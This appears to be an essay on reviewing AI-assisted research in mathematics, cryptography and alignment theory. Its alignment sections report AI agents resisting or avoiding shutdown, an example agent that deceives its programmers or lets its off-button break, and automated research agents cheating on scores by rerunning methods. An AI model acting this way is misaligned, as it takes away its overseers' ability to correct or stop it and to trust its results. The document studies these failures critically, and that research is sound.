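*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found a higher rate in engineering. The study weighted a random sample of 12,866 full texts to represent 1.8 million articles, and estimated that 3.7% of those published in 2025 disclosed AI help with writing. Four-fifths of the disclosures came from a single publisher, so all the others together account for less than one of the 3.7 percentage points. That publisher may have asked about AI use more effectively, for example by building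 the question into its submission process.

Journal policies on AI use seem to make little difference on their own. In He and Bu's data, AI use grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, and they published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use. That is close to the share expected if policies had no effect on disclosure, assuming that journals with and without policies publish the same number of papers on average. He and Bu caution that some policies were too new to have had much effect and that they did not know when each journal had adopted its policy.

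Full disclosure of model use would show referees where to look for particular faults, such as invented citations or a crucial step dismissed as "standard", but it would not identify which papers are wrong. Most of the disclosures He and Bu found concerned writing and editing, so they give little information about whether a person or a model supplied the argument.

Light editing can also change how strongly a paper states its claims. Cokyasar found that words that soften a claim, such as "may", were 13% rarer in engineering abstracts than expected from the trend before 2023, while words that strengthen one, such as "clearly", were 20% more common. The study can't show that models caused this, but if they did, a rule like STOC's that exempts minor edits would miss some of the overclaims they introduce.

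### Reviewers who decline AI-written papers

Some reviewers are acting on their own before journals adopt better rules. Hullman and Siddiq (2026), in their *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, invite colleagues to turn down any paper whose prose appears mostly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers volunteer their time assuming that the authors chose each claim deliberately and are prepared to defend it. Reviewers have less reason to assume this when the prose is AI-written, and they are free to spend their time on other papers.

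Hullman and Siddiq acknowledge that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they don't recommend any method of detecting it. They ask only that reviewers have reasonable grounds and know the limits of their evidence. They oppose accepting or rejecting papers on this evidence alone, and they don't condone breaking confidentiality by uploading manuscripts to detection services. In the long run, they want journals to make sure that authors are accountable before sending papers out for review, so that reviewers don't have to guess.

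The guesses can be unfair. Cokyasar cites research showing that detectors often mistake competent prose by non-native English speakers for machine-written text. Someone who worked out a proof alone and then had a model improve the English might therefore struggle to find a reviewer. Copying a model's proof and rewording every sentence would avoid that problem, though the proof would be riskier because the model supplied the steps.

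Declining to review a paper doesn't detect any errors in it. If the most careful specialists decline and the editor finds less careful replacements, a paper with errors may be more likely to be accepted. Hullman and Siddiq intend the commitment as an incentive for journals to question authors before review, and it could still improve papers if enough reviewers joined and journals did so.

### Models as reviewers

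STOC's committee wants reviewers to use models to help check proofs, find earlier work and understand technical points. Reviewers must still judge the paper themselves and describe in each review how they used AI. Their use of models was another reason to make submissions public, since giving a model a paper that anyone can read does not breach confidentiality.

STOC's *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback* describes a voluntary program for the 2026 conference that let authors run their papers through a tool before the submission deadline. The tool, based on Google's Gemini and optimized for mathematical rigor, was meant to find technical mistakes and suggest improvements.

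Giving the report to the author first is sensible, because the author usually knows the proof best and can quickly dismiss false alarms and fix real errors before referees see the paper. Castillo-Ramirez's experience with published papers suggests that such reports can find real mistakes. It is dangerous, though, for a referee to treat a model's approval as a reason not to read the proof, especially if the authors have already revised the paper until a similar model approved it.

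A model that searches the literature could also catch a false claim of novelty. BJPS gives up these benefits by forbidding referees to share manuscripts with AI, although they may still use AI to look up positions published elsewhere.

FOCS, another leading conference in theoretical computer science, has not yet decided on its rules. Its organizers discussed possible changes to reviewing at a meeting on November 9, 2026. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions through the *FOCS community survey* until January 4, 2027, and the result will not be binding.

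### ProofForum

A paper can also get an open review before it is submitted to a journal. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a website where people post AI-generated proofs and readers can point out a gap, repair it, note that the result is already known, explain the main idea, or eventually certify that the proof appears correct. Trombetti, a mathematics professor in Naples, wants the site to credit people for checking and explaining proofs as well as generating them.

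Trombetti has posted AI-generated papers without checking every detail. The papers claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open questions in group theory. Readers of the site know that the proofs still need checking, whereas posting them on an ordinary preprint server might look careless. The site could also record failed attempts, which would save other people from repeating them and help show the failures that announcements often leave out.

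Trombetti supports checking proofs in Lean but thinks mathematicians also need to understand and reuse the ideas. Human readers could catch all four kinds of failure, including a formal statement that does not match its informal original, but it is hard to find enough readers. ProofForum depends on volunteers, First Proof had to pay its referees, and a long proof of an obscure result may wait indefinitely. Readers need to know whether anyone has checked a proof, even if nobody has reported an error.

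### The panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice results

Experts can respond quickly when a result matters enough. On November 16, 2026, Anthropic shared four papers on lattice cryptography with independent cryptographers and the US government. Lattice cryptography protects data using hard problems about regular grids of points, and governments are adopting it because they expect quantum computers to break older systems. Several of the cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on advances in code-breaking and how to disclose them. The group published its assessment two weeks later, on November 30, the same day Anthropic released the papers.

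In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed whether the new results threatened the systems people use and what those people should do. The group has not published any formal question from Anthropic. It concluded that the main result, a new attack for quantum computers, does not come close to breaking the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack would take far more computation than previously known attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach.

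The attack is significant because of how its cost grows. The standards use lattices built from k components of size n. Leaving out smaller factors, the number of steps is

n^(c log n) = 2^(c (log n)²),

where the logarithms are to base 2 and c depends on k. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64c to 81c, an increase of about 27%. For an attack whose exponent is proportional to n, it would double. The new attack must therefore be faster once n is large enough.

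But the standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security. At that size, even c = 16 gives 2¹⁰²⁴ steps. The group estimated, with the help of AI models, that attacking even the weakest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. It expects researchers to improve the attack but does not know whether they can make it practical. In the meantime, it recommends continuing to move to the new standards and using the highest security level each application can support.

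The assessment helped prevent people from overstating the result's relevance. An accurate report that AI had found a faster attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards would have led many readers to conclude that the standards were broken. As Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, even a formally verified proof need not have the security consequences that people attribute to it. Specialists, unlike Lean, can correct this kind of mistake.

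The group did not certify the proofs. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that no human mathematicians had independently checked them when Anthropic published the papers. Lean had accepted formal versions, but only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, so a mismatch could have gone unnoticed. The conclusion about how much computation the attack needs doesn't depend much on whether the proofs are correct, because an attack that doesn't work isn't a threat either. But the other three papers support the security of lattices without the special structure used in the standards, so an error in them could make people too confident in that security.

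The group's authority is also informal. Otto (2026) notes in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not explained how it chooses which incidents to review or whether it has any formal powers. A security engineer at Anthropic drew attention to the group online and then had to clarify that it was independent of the company. Knodel says news of the group fed rumors that someone had broken widely used encryption, because people took its existence as a sign of disaster.

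The group asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a system survived a serious attack or never faced one.

Its assessment covers only the lattice papers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the new standards. The companies reported them to the US government and have not published the details, so outside cryptographers can't yet assess them in the same way.

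## Reviewing AI-assisted theory in alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental, but some researchers try to prove results about systems that nobody has built yet. They typically define a property such as "safe to switch off" in mathematical terms, prove that a certain design has it, and conclude that real systems with this design would be safe. A proof assistant such as Lean can check only the proof. The conclusion about safety can still be wrong if the definition leaves something out or real systems don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

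### An agent that lets its off-button break

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) shows how this can happen. It imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. The AI could respond by seizing the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it has no reason to interfere.

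Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of whatever it values if nobody presses its off-button, and 4 if someone does. (The numbers are invented.) If the chance of a press is p, the agent's expected total is

10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p.

The agent does better when p is lower, so it has a reason to disable the button or deceive the people who might press it. To remove that reason, its designers pay it an extra 6 units whenever someone presses the button. The expected total becomes

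10(1 − p) + (4 + 6)p = 10.

The agent now expects 10 whatever the chance of a press, so it gains nothing by changing that chance. Lean can confirm the algebra in one line:

```lean
theorem indifferent (p : ℝ) : 10 * (1 - p) + (4 + 6) * p = 10 := by ring
```

Suppose a model drafts the abstract and calls this agent "safe to switch off". That does not follow from the theorem, because buttons wear out. If maintaining the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent expects 9.9 if it maintains the button and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the button break. Nobody can then switch the agent off, even though the theorem is still true.

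Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Such an agent should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell its programmers about it, and any new agents it builds should be corrigible too. An agent that is indifferent to shutdown falls short of this standard because it has no reason to do these things if doing so interferes with its goals at all. Soares and colleagues examined several ways of designing an agent's goals and could not show that any of them met all their requirements.

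The payment must also be almost exactly right. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent that values shutdown too little will give up utility to prevent a press of the button, and one that values it too much will give up utility to cause a press. Suppose that deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 20%, but lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 if nobody presses the button. By their formula, deception is worthwhile if the agent's total utility after a press is below about 9.73. A payment of 6 makes that total 10, so the agent has no reason to deceive the programmers. A payment of 5.7 makes it 9.7, so the agent does better by deceiving them.

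Authors also use the term for different things. The Arbital entry *Utility indifference* gives three aims: the AI wants to keep the switch and its effect intact, doesn't want to prevent a press, and doesn't want to cause one. The payment of 6 achieves only the last two. A paper could prove that its agent is indifferent in this narrower sense and then apply a result about agents that also protect the switch. Each sentence would look right on its own, as in the argument that used "want" in two senses.

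### Getting from a theorem to real systems

People make the same kind of leap without help from language models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines arguments that AI systems would be hard to shut down even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. One of these arguments rests on a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own off-button, leave it alone, or try to prevent it from being pressed. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed.

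Five of the assumptions are familiar principles of rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the outcomes it expects, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. The theorem would not apply to an agent that did care about tampering, if designers could build one. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. What the dog wants in general differs from what it wants once someone has made a request, and an agent's preferences about shutdown might work the same way.

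A less formal argument starts from the observation that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal. But an agent can have several goals, and Thorstad points out that some, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with staying on. An existential catastrophe would also interfere with many goals. The argument therefore needs an assumption about which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

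Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Asking them to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply. The original study shows that some models sometimes avoid shutdown, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe, since the task involved no serious harm.

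Thorstad concludes that these arguments need more assumptions and evidence, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI systems will be easy to shut down. Nobody has measured how often AI-assisted alignment papers claim more than their arguments support. They probably do at least sometimes, because models leave out assumptions and overstate results even in mathematics, where mistakes are easier to catch.

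### How researchers review alignment work now

Much alignment research appears first as preprints, company reports or forum posts. The editors of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for the field, describe the feedback on such work as extremely uneven. A few papers attract close scrutiny, but most work gets no deep expert review. Editors and reviewers at established journals often don't know the field's literature, and machine learning conferences tend to favor short-term gains in what systems can do. A forum post may therefore have no critical comments only because no one has read it carefully.

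LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, set rules for AI-assisted writing in 2025. Authors had to vouch for everything they posted and leave out anything they could not verify or did not understand. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. That comes to 100 minutes for a 5,000-word post, which is enough to read it several times but perhaps not to check a difficult proof.

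In 2026 LessWrong replaced these rules with stricter ones. Text that a model wrote or substantially edited must go in a labelled block, and the site automatically rejects posts that score too high on an AI detector. The moderators regard a post as a kind of testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident in a claim, the author should not have to reply that a model wrote the sentence and that they don't really believe it.

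These rules apply to wording more than to reasoning. Authors who write the text themselves don't have to label arguments that a model helped develop. A model could therefore supply the main step of a proof, and the post would look the same as if the author had worked it out alone. A commenter on LessWrong objected that knowing where the arguments came from matters far more than knowing who chose the words. Another suggested that a better test is whether the author can defend each claim without using a model.

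Authors can misjudge how fully they endorse AI-assisted text. One commenter dictated most of a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and at first noticed no loss of quality. The commenter later reported on LessWrong that the transcripts were "basically useless" and that nearly every sentence had needed replacing, mostly because the dictation had not explained the ideas fully. This is one person's experience, but a moderator also reported that even well-regarded users often make this kind of mistake.

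The EA Forum (2026), which serves the effective altruism movement, tried asking authors to disclose AI use. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially. In July the forum switched to automatic labels based on the AI-text detector Pangram. Readers can learn something about the prose from these labels, but not whether the argument is valid.

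*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, which the LessWrong user eggsyntax posted in September 2025, gives advice to people who believe a model has helped them to a major discovery. Warning signs include a long conversation in which the model confirms the breakthrough, and an author who has never published in the field. The post recommends these checks:

1. Give the work to a different model, with memory turned off, and ask for a critical analysis without revealing who wrote it. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
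2. State a specific hypothesis that an experiment could refute, publish the prediction, and run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, and only then ask other people for feedback.

The first check addresses sycophancy. The second is more demanding because its result does not depend on a model's opinion, but eggsyntax notes that it does not quite apply to pure mathematics. Many theoretical claims in alignment have the same problem, since nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligent agent that does not exist. Researchers can still test an assumption on current systems or look for a small case in which the claim is false.

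### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal opened for submissions in October 2026. It pays its reviewers, with a bonus for finishing early, and publishes a summary of the review with every paper. An earlier plan was to pay $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the summary. Under that plan, a reviewer who finished an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early and wrote the summary would earn $1,500.

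The Alignment Journal plans to have a reviewer write a summary to help readers decide whether a paper is worth their time. The summary will be one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses, caveats and relation to earlier work. Authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept it. The editors tried this on the proceedings of a 2025 conference and found very little conflict between authors and reviewers. This suggests that the two can cooperate, but it doesn't show that the summaries caught errors.

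The Alignment Journal accepts submissions of theorems, frameworks and any "conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". It also encourages more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason. Serious caveats must be prominent, for example in the abstract. If someone had noticed that the indifferent agent may let its button break, a paper on that agent would have to state this near the top.

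One of the first papers under review gives peer reviewers a lot to judge. The paper is about an AI agent that proposes actions to a panel of AI reviewers, each of which may have its own goals. According to the abstract on the Alignment Journal site, a panel can protect a person's interests even if no member shares them, as long as the members' goals cover those interests in the right way. Suppose a person values speed and safety equally, one panel member cares only about speed, and another cares only about safety. If both approve a proposal because it improves what they care about, the person benefits too. But if the panel can accept a proposal over one member's objection, it could approve something fast and dangerous.

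The theorem gives the exact condition under which a panel can tolerate a given number of objections. Lean could check the proof, but a reviewer must also judge whether real AI systems have stable goals of this kind and whether their votes reflect those goals. The abstract partly addresses this by covering members that vote strategically and reporting experiments with existing models. Judging those parts takes different expertise from checking the proof, so the journal may need different reviewers for each. An October copy of the journal's site listed four papers, none of which had all its reviewers yet.

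Philosophical papers are even harder to review. In the discussion of *an alignment journal coming soon*, one commenter argued that most key questions in alignment are philosophical, but admitted that reviewers would find very speculative philosophy especially hard to judge. Jess Riedel, one of the journal's managing editors, worried that appearing even slightly soft could damage a new journal, but also saw no point in a journal that excluded the work that matters. The journal's scope now includes moral philosophy.

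The Alignment Journal lets authors and reviewers use AI models freely but holds them responsible for what they submit. It is developing a system to screen submissions for problems that an editor can confirm quickly, such as a mathematical mistake or a failure to address a standard counterargument. It also expects to give reviewers an AI report on each paper, but only after they have submitted their own first report, so that the AI report doesn't influence their initial assessment.

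The main evidence for these plans comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI review. According to the Alignment Journal, survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common complaint was weak judgment of a paper's novelty and significance. About 49% of reviewers said the AI had missed things that people would catch. These responses are opinions and don't measure what share of errors the AI found.

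The conference's researchers also planted errors in copies of 120 accepted papers. On average, their full review system's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher than a single prompt's. This is better evidence, because the researchers knew where the errors were. But planted errors are usually changes to sound papers, whereas the flaw in the theorem about the indifferent agent is an omission. None of its lines are wrong, so a reviewer has to notice that the model has no term for maintenance.

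### Which research to hand over to models

Researchers disagree about how much alignment research models should do themselves. In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith bases his answer partly on how well people can evaluate the results. Empirical research is easier to evaluate because experiments provide feedback. Conceptual research often lacks both experiments and formal proofs, so evaluation relies more on people's judgment. Carlsmith hopes that automating empirical work first would make it easier to automate conceptual work safely later.

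Anthropic's automated researchers, which the company described in August 2026, worked only on problems with measurable targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train smaller models out of ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. Teams of five agents proposed methods, trained the models and received scores on public benchmarks. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top method improved on the untrained model for all ten faults.

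Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the top scorer of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score.

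Measurable targets did not remove the need for careful reading. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result. The abstract describes the methods as "largely preserving general capability", but scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues explain that their check could rule out a collapse in ability but could not show that ability was unchanged, a limit that readers of the abstract alone might miss.

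For work without such targets, Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise. People's judgment is flawed, so errors can pass unnoticed. In the off-button example, a model could produce many designs with correct theorems and plausible definitions, and a reviewer who approved one too quickly could give developers false confidence in an unsafe system. Training the model on reviewers' approval might also reward persuasive arguments that have gaps, though this is an inference from other settings.

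The Alignment Journal points to *Mirror*, a journal on the inner workings of language models in which language models do all the research and writing. Its main subject can be studied with experiments, which other researchers can rerun to check the results. A journal of purely conceptual papers produced the same way would have no comparable check.

### Matching review practices to failures

Six practices could catch most of the failures that matter here. Nobody has tested them together on alignment papers, so the pairings of practices and failures in this table are inferences, mostly from evidence in mathematics.

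| Practice | Failure it mainly targets | What it could reveal about the off-button paper |
|---|---|---|
| A separate audit of definitions | Correct proof of the wrong statement | "Indifferent" does not include keeping the button in repair. |
| A list of assumptions, with what breaks without each | Hidden assumption | The conclusion requires free maintenance. |
| A Lean proof of the core theorem | Invalid step | The algebra is correct. |
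| A search for counterexamples by another model and a person | Hidden assumption or overclaim | An agent can save 0.1 by neglecting the button. |
| A defense by the author | Any step the author has not understood | The author may not know what the agent does when the button needs repair. |
| A stated limit on the claim | Overclaim | The abstract should not call the agent safe to switch off. |

Thorstad's paper is a good model for auditing definitions. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem requires an agent not to cause its own shutdown button to be pressed. Thorstad drops this requirement, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. Reviewers using the two definitions would reach different verdicts on the same agent. In mathematics, audits by Browning and colleagues caught mistakes that expert review had missed, which supports a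 separate audit. Misformalization is probably at least as common in alignment theory, where authors often have to invent their definitions, but this is an inference.

Someone other than the author should do the audit, preferably before reading the proof. The auditor could write down what "safe to switch off" should include and then compare that list with the formal definition. For the off-button paper, comparing the definition with the requirements that Soares and colleagues published in 2015 would have exposed the gap.

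*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) is the best example of a paper that lists its assumptions. It presents a later design for an agent that people can shut down, and argues that the agent meets six requirements, including protecting its own shutdown behavior. The paper states that this depends on three formal conditions, suitable physical safeguards, and an ordinary reward that gives the agent no separate reason to manipulate the shutdown button. A reader can check each condition against a proposed system.

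A useful list also states what happens when an assumption fails. For the off-button paper it might look like this:

| Assumption | What breaks without it |
|---|---|
| The payment exactly covers the loss from a press. | With a payment of 5, the agent gains by preventing a press. With 7, it gains by causing one. |
| The agent's expectations stay the same. | If it comes to expect 12 from staying on, a payment of 6 no longer covers the loss. |
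| Maintaining the button is free. | The agent lets the button break. |
| Any agent it builds has the same arrangement. | People may be able to switch off the first agent but not its successors. |
| Pressing the button really stops the agent. | The agent collects its payment and keeps working. |

The fourth row describes a known problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found that a simple version of utility indifference did not make AI systems preserve their shutdown behavior in the agents they created. Browning and colleagues found missing assumptions in published theorems, which suggests that such lists are needed. No one has tested whether asking authors for a list would prevent these gaps.

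If the core theorem were checked in Lean, reviewers could skip the proof and spend more time on the definitions and assumptions, as with the Riemann hypothesis. They should still compare the formal statement with the paper's conclusion, because the Lean line about the indifferent agent includes neither a button nor a maintenance cost.

Authors can learn more from Lean if they also try to formalize the conclusion. For the off-button paper, they would try to prove that the agent expects at least as much when it maintains the button as when it doesn't. The attempt would fail because 9.9 is less than 10, but it would reveal the problem only if someone thought to include maintenance in the model. The Alignment Journal invites submissions of failed formalizations, which gives researchers a reason to publish such discoveries.

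The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theoretical problems, filters ideas mainly by searching for counterexamples. ARC is unsatisfied with an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible story in which the algorithm eventually fails. This lets them reject many ideas on paper. They acknowledge that they may also reject methods that would work in practice because real systems have some helpful structure.

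A second model can search widely for counterexamples with little effort, and a person can judge whether the scenarios it produces are realistic. Castillo-Ramirez's checks of published papers and the errors that OSVerify found both support this approach in mathematics, but extending that evidence to conceptual arguments is an inference. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence than finding one, since automated graders also accept some wrong proofs. Reviewers should therefore record which possibilities the model and the person checked, including a worn-out button, a wrong payment or a new agent without a button.

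Reviewers can ask the author to defend the argument. STOC requires a recorded talk, and LessWrong's moderators want authors to be able to answer for their claims. In a live conversation, a reviewer could also change the example and ask what happens. An author who understands the indifferent agent should be able to work out within a minute how a maintenance cost of 0.1 affects it.

The evidence for this practice is the weakest of the six. Nobody has published a measurement of how many errors these conversations with authors catch. They are most likely to help when a model supplied a step that the author never worked through. In forum moderators' experience, authors misjudge their own AI-assisted text. That is a reason to ask questions instead of accepting a signed statement, but it is only an impression.

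The Alignment Journal already requires prominent caveats that limit a paper's claims, and its reviewers can add their own in the published summary. The cryptographers' assessment of Anthropic's lattice results is an example of how useful such caveats can be. No study has measured whether caveats stop readers from overestimating a result.

An abstract should state a result's limits in the same sentence as the result, because people often repeat abstracts without the caveats that appear later in the paper. An accurate abstract for the off-button paper could read: "We prove that an exact payment can remove an agent's incentive to change the chance that someone presses its off-button, provided that maintaining the button is free. If maintenance costs anything, the agent may let the button break."
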